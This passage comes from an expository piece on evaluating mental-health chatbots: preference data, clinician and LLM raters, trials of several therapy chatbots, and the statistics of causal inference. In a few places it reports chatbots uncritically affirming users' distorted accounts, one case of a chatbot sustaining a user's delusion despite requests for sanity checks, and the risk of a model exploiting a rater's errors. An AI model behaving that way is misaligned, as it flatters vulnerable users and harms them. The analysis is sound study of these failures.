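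### Collusion and the unreliable account

Clinicians may be more useful for judging when to take a user's account at face value. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026), a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, applies the psychiatric idea of collusion to AI. A clinician colludes by uncritically accepting an account that is unreliable in ways the patient may not recognise. This counts as an error even if the patient was honest.

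Psychiatrists learn to test a patient's account without assuming it is false. They compare it with what they observe, what relatives report and how an illness usually develops. Tahseen gives the examples of a patient who plays down psychotic symptoms to avoid compulsory detention and another who exaggerates distress to obtain a controlled drug.

An AI system can have a similar problem when nobody has assessed how reliable the user's account is, training rewards agreement with that account, and nothing in the system checks it against other evidence. All three conditions hold when the mother rates reply A. The chatbot has only her version of the row, she is likely to rate its reply highly for taking her side, and nobody asks her son. Once her rating enters the preference data, the model learns from it as if she had been right.

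Tahseen argues that the comparison fits preference data and live conversations best. It fits the initial training on large amounts of text less well, because the main problem there is which texts to include. As evidence that chatbots often fail to challenge delusions, she cites sources including *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). She also cites an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The rated conversations were not representative, and the analysis could not confirm that anybody had been misled.

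Tahseen's main proposal for training is a set of written rules for people who label preference data. The rules would specify when raters should prefer a reply that gently challenges an apparently distorted account over one that affirms it, especially in psychosis, mania and crises. Developers would publish the rules, report how well raters agreed when using them, and test the model before and after training. She acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that involving clinicians in this way makes chatbots safer.

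A clinician labelling a transcript can't contact the son either, so she may recognise that the mother's account is one-sided but can't find out what happened. Rules that favour replies challenging the user's account could also do harm when the account is true. A woman who writes that her husband is tracking her phone may sound paranoid but be right. The safest rule would therefore favour replies that ask questions and suggest ways to check, since these are useful whether or not the account is accurate.

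### When a language model imitates the clinician

Clinicians are expensive, so researchers often have a language model apply the clinicians' criteria. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) used this method to build PsychoCounsel-Preference, a dataset of about 36,000 comparisons between replies to people seeking counselling.

1. Academics in social work and psychiatry helped to write seven principles: empathy, relevance, clarity, avoiding harmful content, encouraging self-exploration, supporting autonomy and matching the person's readiness to change.
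2. The researchers collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, answer each one.
3. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and the researchers averaged the seven scores.
4. They paired the replies to the same message and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least one point.

Two psychotherapists then checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed on 174, or 87%, and on average matched GPT-4o's choice 88.5% of the time. Assuming they would agree on half the pairs by chance, their kappa is 0.74, far above the 0.40 in the earlier example. But the researchers had already removed pairs whose replies scored similarly, where guidance would most help a reasonably good chatbot. Replies A and B might have been excluded for this reason, since both comfort the mother.

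Reward models trained on the dataset matched GPT-4o's choices in about 98% of test pairs. The therapists agreed with those choices less often, so the reward models had probably also learned some preferences that the therapists did not share. The researchers then used the dataset and reward models to train a small chatbot. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the chatbot's replies to its own 87% of the time. The therapists also preferred the chatbot overall, and they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts in 82.5% of cases. Without a length limit, however, the therapists usually found GPT-4o's replies clearer.

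Human judgement may cost less than it seems. Each therapist received $1,500, at about $60 an hour, for judging 400 pairs and scoring further replies, or roughly three minutes per item. At that rate, one professional opinion on every training pair would cost about $100,000, which is a lot for a university team but little for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Language models can also score human therapy. In *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT rate 79 therapy transcripts on a scale that trained people usually take a long time to apply. Its ratings agreed moderately with the reference ratings, but the transcripts came from the scale's manual, where examples are likely to be clearer than ordinary sessions. That agreement may be good enough for studying averages across many sessions, but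 a chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to exploit their consistent errors.

A model trained to imitate clinicians' ratings also adopts one answer to questions on which clinicians differ. Iftikhar and colleagues count phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" as deceptive empathy, because they suggest a human connection that isn't there. In an example from Zhang, Eack and Chen, the winning reply opens with "I can sense the immense distress and fear that you've been experiencing", and the researchers praise its deep empathy. Training on Zhang, Eack and Chen's principles would encourage language that Iftikhar and colleagues regard as an ethical violation.

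The same example shows how a judge can miss a risk its criteria leave out. The person describes growing paranoia, including fears that people are poisoning them and that relatives will kill them, and suspects something more than anxiety. They still recognise the thoughts as illogical, but a clinician would want to rule out early psychosis. Both replies sensibly ask about other symptoms, but neither asks whether the person is safe or suggests a medical assessment. The winning reply offers to look for "patterns or triggers" and to work on grounding techniques. None of the seven principles explicitly requires a reply to recognise a possible emergency. The safety principle covers only harmful content in the reply itself, so a warm, well-written reply that overlooked a psychotic episode could still score highly. Zhang, Eack and Chen say that a therapist should review such replies before any client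 sees them.

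## What have trials of whole chatbots shown?

A chatbot can satisfy clinicians and still do its users no good. Randomised trials of the whole product can show whether it helps.

Four such trials tested chatbots built on generative AI. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) studied Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College designed to treat people with diagnosable problems. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied Kai, a commercial platform. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy app ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app.

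| Chatbot | Participants | Control group | Length | Extra fall in depression, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | Waiting list | 4 weeks with daily prompts, then 4 without | 3.7 points at 8 weeks |
| Kai | 995 distressed students in Israel | Waiting list, and group therapy | 12 weeks, with a follow-up 3 months later | 2.0 points against the waiting list, 0.7 against group therapy |
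| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.7 points for ChatMind, 2.5 for ChatGPT |
| Flourish | 486 US students | Waiting list | 6 weeks | No significant difference |

The points are on the PHQ-9. Therabot's lead over the other chatbots is partly due to who took part. Its depressed users started at about 15.5, while students in the Kai trial started at an average of 7.9 (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*), so the students had much less room to improve.

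### Why a 51% fall is not a 51% effect

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports the best-known figure from these trials, a 51% fall in depression symptoms among depressed Therabot users over eight weeks. People on the waiting list improved too. In the journal article, depression scores fell by an average of 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it.

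effect of Therabot = 7.9 − 4.2 = 3.7 points

People who had no access to Therabot therefore improved more than half as much as those who had it. Some of that improvement was probably regression to the mean, and some was ordinary recovery or help from elsewhere. Therabot's effect is a fall of about 24% from the starting score of 15.5. That is still a good result, because it exceeds the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change on the PHQ-9 that usually matters to patients. But the comparison rests on only some of the 210 participants, because the trial also covered people with anxiety and eating problems.

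The same error is easy to make in small studies. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a pilot in which 15 mothers used a chatbot and 13 joined a book club. After three months, anxiety had fallen by 2.0 points in the chatbot group and 1.5 points in the book club. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about two times in three if the chatbot and the book club had the same effect (P = 0.65). But the fall was statistically significant in the chatbot group (P = 0.02) and not in the book club (P = 0.11), so a company could truthfully advertise that anxiety fell significantly only among the mothers who used its chatbot.

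### What the control group gets

The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group receives. Suppose scores in a chatbot group fall by five points. The figures below are invented, but their order is typical.

| The control group gets | Their scores fall by | Estimated effect of the chatbot | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | 2 points | 3 points | Is having the chatbot better than waiting for it? |
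| Usual care, such as visits to a doctor | 3 points | 2 points | Does the chatbot add to the help people already get? |
| An active control, such as a workbook | 4 points | 1 point | Does the chatbot add anything beyond time, attention and hope? |

The chatbot is equally good in all three rows. Comparing it with a waiting list tends to make it look better than it is, because people in both groups know what they have been given. If researchers promise the mother a chatbot next month, she may put off seeing her doctor until then, and so do worse than if she had never joined the trial. Those who get the chatbot at once may feel hopeful, or want to thank the researchers with a good score.

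Usual care is the relevant comparison for a health service deciding whether to buy a chatbot. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa among patients already waiting for therapy in London. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points in those offered Wysa and 2.59 in the others. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, randomised only 76, and then lost 30 of them. With 46 people left and such widely varying scores, the true difference could have been about three points in either direction.

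Active controls are the hardest to beat. The makers of Limbic Care found that their app did no better than a PDF workbook. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reviewed trials in students. The controls ranged from waiting lists to other chatbots, and the programmes lasted from one to 16 weeks. Averaging results across such different trials would not answer any of the three questions in the table.

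### Kai against group therapy

The Kai trial is unusual because it compared the chatbot with both a waiting list and face-to-face group therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 336 students to Kai, 331 to group therapy and 328 to the waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on the GAD-7 was 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than with the waiting list. Well-being and life satisfaction were also better with Kai, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

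The anxiety figures for students in group therapy and students who got nothing are almost identical, so the group therapy is a weak benchmark for anxiety. One reason may be that the weekly sessions had around 20 participants, according to the French medical publisher Vidal, which would leave each student little time to speak. The trial shows that Kai did more for anxiety than those sessions did. It doesn't show how Kai compares with therapy that works, though several news outlets reported the result as AI doing better than group therapy.

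Group therapy seems to have helped more with depression. Kai's advantage on depression was 1.99 points over the waiting list but only 0.68 over group therapy, so group therapy beat the waiting list by about 1.3 points. Kai's lead over group therapy was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the students. For depression, then, the evidence supports Kai over a waiting list but not over a psychologist-led group of 20.

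Much of the difference in anxiety also came from the control groups getting worse. Average anxiety fell from 7.27 to 6.28 among Kai users but rose in both of the other groups. Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 may have caused the rise, since it happened at about the time the first students were finishing the programme. Preventing a rise in anxiety is a real benefit, but students who aren't living through a war might not benefit as much.

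Some details of the trial are reasons for caution. Shoshani is Kai.ai's chief psychologist as well as a professor, according to HCPLive. The trial began on 1 April 2025, but the public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from 12 May. Researchers register a trial so that readers can check that they did not choose their outcomes after seeing the data. The six-week delay is a minor fault here, because nobody could have finished the 12 weeks by then. The entry also includes a prediction that Kai would reduce substance use, but Shoshani and colleagues do not list this among their five main outcomes.

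### A therapy chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

Developers of therapy apps claim their products are better for distressed people than a general assistant. Kuta and colleagues are among the few to have tested this claim. One group of participants used ChatMind, which guides people towards a small practical step in the style of solution-focused therapy. A second group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires. The two chatbot groups were asked to complete nine sessions in three weeks.

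The ChatMind and ChatGPT groups both did better than the control group on the PHQ-9, by 2.67 points (*d* = 0.47) and 2.47 points (*d* = 0.44) respectively. Neither chatbot made a significant difference to anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale, which also measures how far depression interferes with daily life. If people were really less depressed, they would probably show some improvement on that scale too.

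The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers had predicted that ChatMind would help, so they used a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. After correction for the eight planned comparisons, the P value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-tailed test, which is more common, would have given about 0.09. The researchers had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and the control group, and did not correct it for the number of tests.

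The trial was too small to show that a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT are equally good. The estimated difference between them was 0.19 points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. The whole benefit of either chatbot would fit inside that range. A trial would need about 500 people in each group to detect a one-point difference reliably, and these groups had 44 and 60.

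### Who is missing at the end

Participants dropped out of all of these trials. Vidal reports that about a third of the students in each group dropped out of the Kai trial. In the Flourish trial, 74% of the app group and 70% of the control group completed the last survey.

Dropout can make a useless chatbot appear to work. Suppose that people in both groups would average 10 on the PHQ-9 at the end of a trial. In the chatbot group, the third who are doing worst, with an average of 12, get tired of the chatbot and leave, so the remaining two-thirds average 9. If a random third of the control group leaves, the rest of that group still averages 10, and the chatbot appears to have lowered depression by one point. This bias can therefore occur even when the dropout rate is the same in both groups.

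Researchers usually respond with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everybody in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the product. Statistical models then estimate the missing answers from the answers people gave. This works if, for example, people with high starting scores are more likely to leave, but not if people leave because of something that happened after their last questionnaire.

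Kuta and colleagues give two counts of dropout that are hard to reconcile. In one, about 63% of participants completed the final survey, with similar rates in all three groups. In the other, 66% of the ChatMind group dropped out, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the controls. The second count would weaken the comparison much more, because ChatMind's result would depend on the third of its users who stayed.

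### Students and new mothers

The Flourish trial tested whether a chatbot can help people before they become ill. Students could talk to Sunnie, the app's chatbot, and got suggestions for short activities, such as paying somebody a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by a third of a standard deviation. They also reported less loneliness, more resilience and a stronger sense of belonging. Their mindfulness held steady, while it declined among those on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

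The evidence for these gains is fragile. Cachia and colleagues tested eight main outcomes over time and found P values between 0.02 and 0.05 for six of them. A strict correction for eight tests would require a value below about 0.006, and none of the six would pass. It is unlikely that all six are flukes, but they aren't independent findings, because a student who likes the app may give slightly better answers to everything. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third member of the team holds shares in it.

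Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reported that access to a health chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers. A trial that enrols mothers in general could miss a real benefit for depression, because only about one in eight women has symptoms of it around the time of a birth. If the chatbot lowers depression by three points in those who have symptoms, the average effect across all mothers is 3 / 8, or less than 0.4 points. Only a trial with thousands of participants would detect it.

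Many health chatbots are also not designed to treat depression. Rosie is an English-language chatbot related to the one in the Spanish pilot. The registration of a trial of Rosie (copy on Syfrah) lists depression after 12 months as a main outcome, alongside emergency-room visits and attendance at the baby's check-ups. Such a chatbot might increase attendance at check-ups without making mothers happier.

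Woebot, which teaches CBT techniques, has had better results with new mothers. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* (2025), over 70% of Woebot users improved by a clinically significant amount on at least one scale, compared with 30% of a control group. The control group's figure is that high partly because anyone measured on several scales has several chances to improve on one of them.

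### A study with no control group

The study with the most impressive results also had the weakest design. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people who used Ash, a chatbot trained on therapy transcripts. Hull and Zhang work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Users' average PHQ-9 depression score fell from 15.5 to 10.2 over ten weeks, an effect size of 0.93. They also felt less lonely and saw other people more often.

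The Ash study had no control group. Its effect size of 0.93 compares the same people before and after, so it isn't comparable to the average of 0.61 for psychotherapy that Hull and colleagues set beside it, which comes from trials that subtract the improvement in a control group. Ash users improved by 5.3 points in ten weeks. People on the Therabot trial's waiting list, who probably started at about the same level, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without a chatbot. One can't subtract one study's result from another's, but the comparison suggests that most of the improvement could have happened without Ash. About a quarter of Ash users were also in therapy with a human, and more than a third took psychiatric medication.

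Hull and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They argue that the improvement exceeds three published benchmarks: the typical improvement in control groups, the placebo effect of digital treatments, and the rate at which depression clears up by itself. But they compare Ash with each benchmark separately, even though the placebo effect and natural recovery act on the same person at the same time.

How participants were selected adds to the doubt. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305. Everyone included had scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety at the start, which guarantees some regression to the mean. They had also completed at least one later questionnaire, which excludes anyone who tried Ash and gave up at once. Even in this selected group, 48% showed little change over time.

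The study is still useful for its intended purpose of describing how people use such a product outside a trial. Among the people analysed, 97% had at least one session in the first two weeks, and 43% were still using Ash in weeks seven to ten. The researchers call for randomised trials to establish whether Ash works.

### How trials count harm

Some people can be seriously harmed even when participants improve on average, so trials report harm separately, usually in two ways. One is deterioration, the share of people whose scores worsened by more than measurement error would explain. The other is adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences during the trial, whether or not the chatbot caused them. An adverse event is serious if, for example, somebody dies or has to go to hospital.

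In the Ash study, 3.8% of users had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 after ten weeks, which Hull and colleagues compare favourably with 12% for people on waiting lists in other research. But such figures can miss people who get worse and delete the app, because they never fill in the last questionnaire. If 1,000 people start, 300 stay and 4% of those get worse, the reported rate is 4%, even if 12% of the 700 who left also got worse and the true rate is 9.6%.

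The number of adverse events a trial reports depends mostly on how thoroughly researchers look for them. Kuta and colleagues report none in three weeks, and 2 Minute Medicine reports none for Woebot. In the Limbic Care trial, more than a third of participants reported at least one, both in the group with the app and in the group with only the workbook, so the high figure probably doesn't mean the app was dangerous.

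Standard definitions also leave out some of the harms chatbots cause. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 11% of users reported negative experiences such as feeling misunderstood, being flattered or getting wrong information. Few researchers would record these as medical events, even though bad advice about a marriage can do more damage than a week of poor sleep.

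Vidal reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, in which 336 people used Kai. As a rule of thumb, when a trial finds no serious events, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of people. The true rate could therefore be as high as 3 / 336, or 0.9%, which would mean about 9,000 serious events among a million users. The trial also excluded students with suicidal thoughts, who are at the greatest risk.

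The same rule applies to safety checks. Ash's automatic classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for a possible crisis. The researchers then checked 1,200 random sessions for crises the classifiers had missed and found none. That is reassuring, but up to 3 in 1,200 sessions, or about 18 in the whole study, could still have contained a missed crisis.

Heinz and colleagues report that staff supervising Therabot intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The trial therefore doesn't show how safe the same model would be if a company released it without those staff. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to operate fully on its own in mental health.

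### What a developer can claim afterwards

In the Kai trial, distressed students in Israel who were offered Kai in 2025 were about two points less anxious on average after 12 weeks than students on a waiting list. A developer who applies this result outside any of those conditions, such as to another chatbot, another group of people or a longer period, is guessing.

People may differ in how much they benefit, which an average effect doesn't show. Therabot's average effect of 3.7 points could mean that every depressed user improved by 3.7 points, or that half improved by 7.4 and half didn't improve at all. The Kai trial's results may not apply to users of a general assistant, because the trial left out students who were suicidal, psychotic, on psychiatric medication or already in therapy, and a general assistant talks to people in all of these groups every day.

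The trials also measured the effect of each whole programme, including features other than conversation. Kai's users got exercises and motivational messages, and professionals could step in during an emergency. "Conversation is only one layer," Shoshani said in PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. Flourish added badges, reminders and weekly summaries. To find out what the conversations contribute, researchers would have to give a control group the same app with the chatbot switched off.

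A trial is even less able to identify which replies helped. The 106 people who had Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,500 in total, and the trial yields one difference in depression scores for all of them. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai improved more, and Hull and colleagues found the same with Ash. These findings do not show that training a chatbot to build a stronger alliance would make people better, because nobody randomised the alliance, and students who are already recovering may think better of the chatbot they are using.

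Finally, the result applies only to the version people used. Even during these trials, the products changed somewhat. ChatGPT switched users to a smaller model when they reached their message limit, and Flourish adjusted Sunnie's style to each student's feedback. Retraining changes a model far more. If a developer used the Therabot conversations to train a new model, it might be better, but the 3.7-point result would not apply to it. Showing that a new version was no more than one point worse than the old one on the PHQ-9 would take several weeks and roughly 1,000 new participants each time.

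Companies often test a new version on things that are quicker to measure than its benefit to users. Woebot Health ran a trial of generative AI in a digital mental health programme, and Campellone (2025) concluded that, with the right safeguards, the AI preserved the user experience and the relationship with users. Both are reasonable to check before release, but people can like a new version as much as the old one and still benefit less from it.

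## Can a later outcome be traced to a single reply?

Suppose the chatbot sent the mother reply A, which took her side, and a month later she scores 12 on the PHQ-9. To know what reply A did to her, we would have to know what she would have scored if the chatbot had sent reply B instead. If the answer is 11, B would have left her one point better off. Statisticians write the two scores as *Y*(A) and *Y*(B) and define the effect as the difference between them:

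effect of sending B instead of A = *Y*(B) − *Y*(A)

Only *Y*(A) happens, so nobody can calculate this effect for one person. Researchers can estimate its average over many people if those who received A were otherwise like those who received B.

This comparison changes only tonight's reply and doesn't control what happens afterwards. The effect of reply B therefore includes what the mother says when the chatbot asks what led up to the row, and how the chatbot responds. That makes the effect specific to one version of the chatbot. If an update makes the chatbot worse at following up its own questions, reply B may stop helping even though its wording is the same.

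### Different people get different replies

A chatbot adapts its replies to the person. For example, it mostly asks what led up to a row when a mother seems calm enough to think about it. Suppose 200 mothers write about a row, and the reply makes no difference to any of them. A month later, the 100 with mild distress average 6 on the PHQ-9, and the 100 with severe distress average 16. If the calmer mothers are mostly those with mild distress, the chatbot's question will tend to be followed by lower scores even though it had no effect.

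| Reply | Mothers with mild distress | Mothers with severe distress | Average PHQ-9 a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 8 |

Mothers who received B end up six points lower, although B did nothing for them. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the severity of distress, affects both the reply and the outcome. Comparing mothers with equally severe distress would remove the gap, but researchers can do that only if they know how severe the distress was.

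Unlike a human counsellor's, a chatbot's choice of reply depends only on the text and settings it receives and on a random draw, so a company can record everything that influences it. In principle, the company could then compare people who received different replies after identical conversations. But conversations are almost never identical, and if the model sends B to nearly everyone who writes a certain kind of message, there will be almost no A replies to compare.

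The effects of later replies are also difficult to assess because each reply responds to what came before. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, point out that counsellors say "you're welcome" just after clients thank them. The phrase will therefore be more common in conversations that went well, but saying it more often wouldn't improve them.

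The first reply affects the mother's mood halfway through the chat, and her mood then affects the second reply. An analyst who ignores her mood will credit the second reply with calm that the first one produced. But if the analyst compares only mothers who were equally calm at that point, the comparison leaves out part of the first reply's effect. Statistical methods can deal with this by weighting some conversations more than others, but they need an accurate estimate of how likely the chatbot was to send each reply.

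The effect of a reply may also depend on the rest of the sequence. Reply B's question might help only if the chatbot then listens to the answer. With two possible replies at each of 20 turns, there are more than a million possible sequences, and no developer will see most of them. Anderson and colleagues note that in published accounts of people drawn into delusions, the harm rarely came from one catastrophic reply. In one case, the chatbot kept the story going even after the user asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress. Removing any single reply would probably have changed little, so it makes more sense to attribute the harm to the pattern of replies.

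Finally, the son may fail an exam or the mother may lose her job. Such events don't bias the comparison if they are unrelated to the reply, but they make people's scores vary more, so a small effect is harder to detect.

### Daily AI use and depression

Confounding can mislead researchers even when they study AI use as a whole. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 about how often they used AI for any purpose. About one in ten used it at least daily. These daily users scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used AI, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area. They also had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

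AI may have made these people more depressed, depression may have led them to use AI (reverse causation), or something else, such as losing a job, may have led to both. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit all three explanations equally well.

Very little reverse causation could produce this result. By the survey's raw counts, about 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with just under 10% of the others. If depression led three in every hundred depressed people to take up daily use, the survey results would look much the same even if AI harmed nobody.

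The details don't settle whether AI use causes depression. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points above non-users, which is no worse than people who used it once a day. If the harm built up with use, the heaviest users should have scored worse. Personal use was linked to depression, but use for work or school was not. That could mean that personal conversations do harm, or that unhappy people have more of them. Social media use didn't explain the link, but the researchers could not adjust for existing psychiatric problems.

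*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and overall frequency of AI use after adjustment. When it separated use by purpose, chatting for companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms, but the associations for programming and writing assistance were slightly stronger. Programming with AI probably doesn't cause depressive symptoms. Students with heavy workloads may be more stressed and also use AI more for their assignments, and a similar explanation could apply to companionship.

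Following people over time gives better evidence. Perlis and colleagues did this with an earlier set of surveys in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). In an emulated trial, researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it with data on people who made their own choices. Perlis and colleagues compared frequent users, who used AI at least several times a week, with everyone else, weighting the data to make the groups more alike. By the follow-up, the change in depression scores was 0.18 points better for frequent users than for the others, with a 95% interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse.

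This makes a large average harm unlikely and suggests that most of the gap in the other survey had causes other than AI. But only 16.3% of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up. The comparison would also miss any effects AI had before the first survey, and the researchers do not rule out harm to vulnerable people. The 95% interval is about 1.5 points wide for a comparison of months of frequent use with little or none, and a single reply would have a far smaller effect.

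### What counselling transcripts can show

Researchers have long used transcripts to try to learn which ways of talking help. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) examined 80,000 text-message conversations between people in crisis and hundreds of counsellors, and reports actionable strategies associated with successful counselling. But a strategy may be associated with success either because it works or because counsellors find it easier to use with people who are easier to help.

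Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tried to separate these explanations using data from Crisis Text Line, a free American service. They studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors who had each handled at least 80 conversations. They measured whether the texter rated the conversation helpful, and whether it came to a proper close or the texter just stopped replying. Only 29% of conversations received a rating, and 87% of those ratings were positive.

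The researchers asked which counsellors a service should give more conversations to, so they compared counsellors' general habits, such as writing long messages. They dealt with two sources of bias.

1. Counsellors on different shifts meet different people. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations in the morning but 22% in the afternoon. Within a shift, the service assigned people to counsellors more or less at random, so the researchers compared only counsellors who had worked the same shifts.
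2. A friendly client can make a counsellor sound more cheerful and also give a better rating. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in half of the conversations and the outcomes in the other half, with different clients.

Several apparent effects shrank or disappeared. Counsellors with a more positive tone seemed to have better outcomes, but largely because of which clients they were talking to. Long conversations were more likely to close properly, but mainly because abandoned conversations are cut short. Counsellors' tendencies to write longer messages and to echo the client's words still predicted better ratings after both corrections.

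These remaining effects were modest. A model based on counsellors' past habits picked the better-rated of two counsellors on the same shift 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a simulation, giving all the conversations in a shift to the quarter of counsellors whom the model ranked highest improved ratings in 74% of shifts. Zhang and colleagues present this as a reason to run a real experiment, not as a substitute for one. The method also depends on random assignment within shifts, which was imperfect because the service prioritised clear cases of suicidal thinking.

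Zhang and colleagues' findings are also about counsellors. They warn that telling counsellors to write more may not help, because long messages could be a sign of some other quality, such as eloquence. For the same reason, the result doesn't justify rewarding a chatbot for long replies.

A chatbot developer could use the same method by running several versions at once, in place of the counsellors, and assigning users to them at random. The developer could then see which of the versions' habits went with better outcomes. However, Crisis Text Line's clients seldom came back, which let the researchers treat each conversation as separate. Somebody who talks to the same chatbot every night carries the effects of one conversation into the next, so the developer would have to measure each version's habits in one group of users and its outcomes in another.

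Crisis Text Line's outcomes were also immediate. *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020) had better outcome data, because patients completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 before every therapy session. The team, from the company Ieso Digital Health, studied 14,899 patients in England who had CBT with a human therapist by typed messages. A trained model sorted what the therapists wrote into 24 categories. More use of CBT techniques was associated with higher odds of reliable improvement (odds ratio 1.11), and more talk unrelated to therapy with lower odds (0.89). An odds ratio of 1.11 would raise an improvement rate of 50% to about 53%.

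Ewbank and colleagues conclude that their findings support the principle that CBT techniques help. Trials of CBT give good reason to believe this, but the transcripts add little evidence. A therapist can get through more exercises with a patient who is already recovering, and a patient with serious problems at home may need to spend the session talking about them.

Text may also contain much less information about recovery than about satisfaction. *Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* (Imel, Tanana and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 20 million messages from 166,644 clients of the therapy app Talkspace. The content of the messages correlated at 0.46 with clients' satisfaction but only 0.13 with the change in their depression scores, so it accounted for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction and less than 2% of the variation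 in improvement. Some of the difference arises because changes in depression scores contain a lot of measurement error. Even so, a model trained on these transcripts would learn what pleased clients much more easily than what made them better.

### A million people for one comparison

Random assignment would solve the problem of confounding, but the effect of one reply on depression a month later is probably tiny. If a good month with a chatbot lowers the PHQ-9 by 2 points, and 40 replies contribute equally, each reply contributes 0.05 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need this many people in each group:

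*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With a standard deviation of 5 and an effect of 0.05, the last term is 100², or 10,000, and *n* is about 157,000. If only 30% of people answer the follow-up, the researchers must enrol about 520,000 in each group, or more than a million in all.

Even this is optimistic. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the standard deviation of the PHQ-9 was 6.7, and in their emulated trial about 16% of people returned. With those figures, each group would need about 1.7 million people. Collecting a depression score beforehand helps because researchers can then adjust for some of the initial differences between people. If the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, the number required falls by 49%, but the mother would have to fill in a questionnaire before getting an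 answer about her son.

A company with 900 million weekly users could find a million people for one comparison, but preference training uses many thousands of comparisons. Ten thousand comparisons of this size would need about 10 billion people, more than the world's population. Developers could reuse the same people by randomising many of their replies, but each person's score after a month would then reflect all of those replies.

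### Randomising many small decisions

Randomising repeatedly works much better when the outcome is immediate. In a micro-randomised trial, software randomises each person many times. Health researchers devised this design for phone apps that send prompts, such as a suggestion to take a walk. A trial of chatbot replies could work the same way.

1. The developer defines the moments that count, such as any message in which a parent describes a row, and two acceptable kinds of reply.
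2. At each of these moments, the software chooses one kind at random and records the choice.
3. A few minutes later, it asks the parent to rate their mood from 0 to 100.
4. Researchers compare the average rating after each kind of reply, across all the parents and all the moments.

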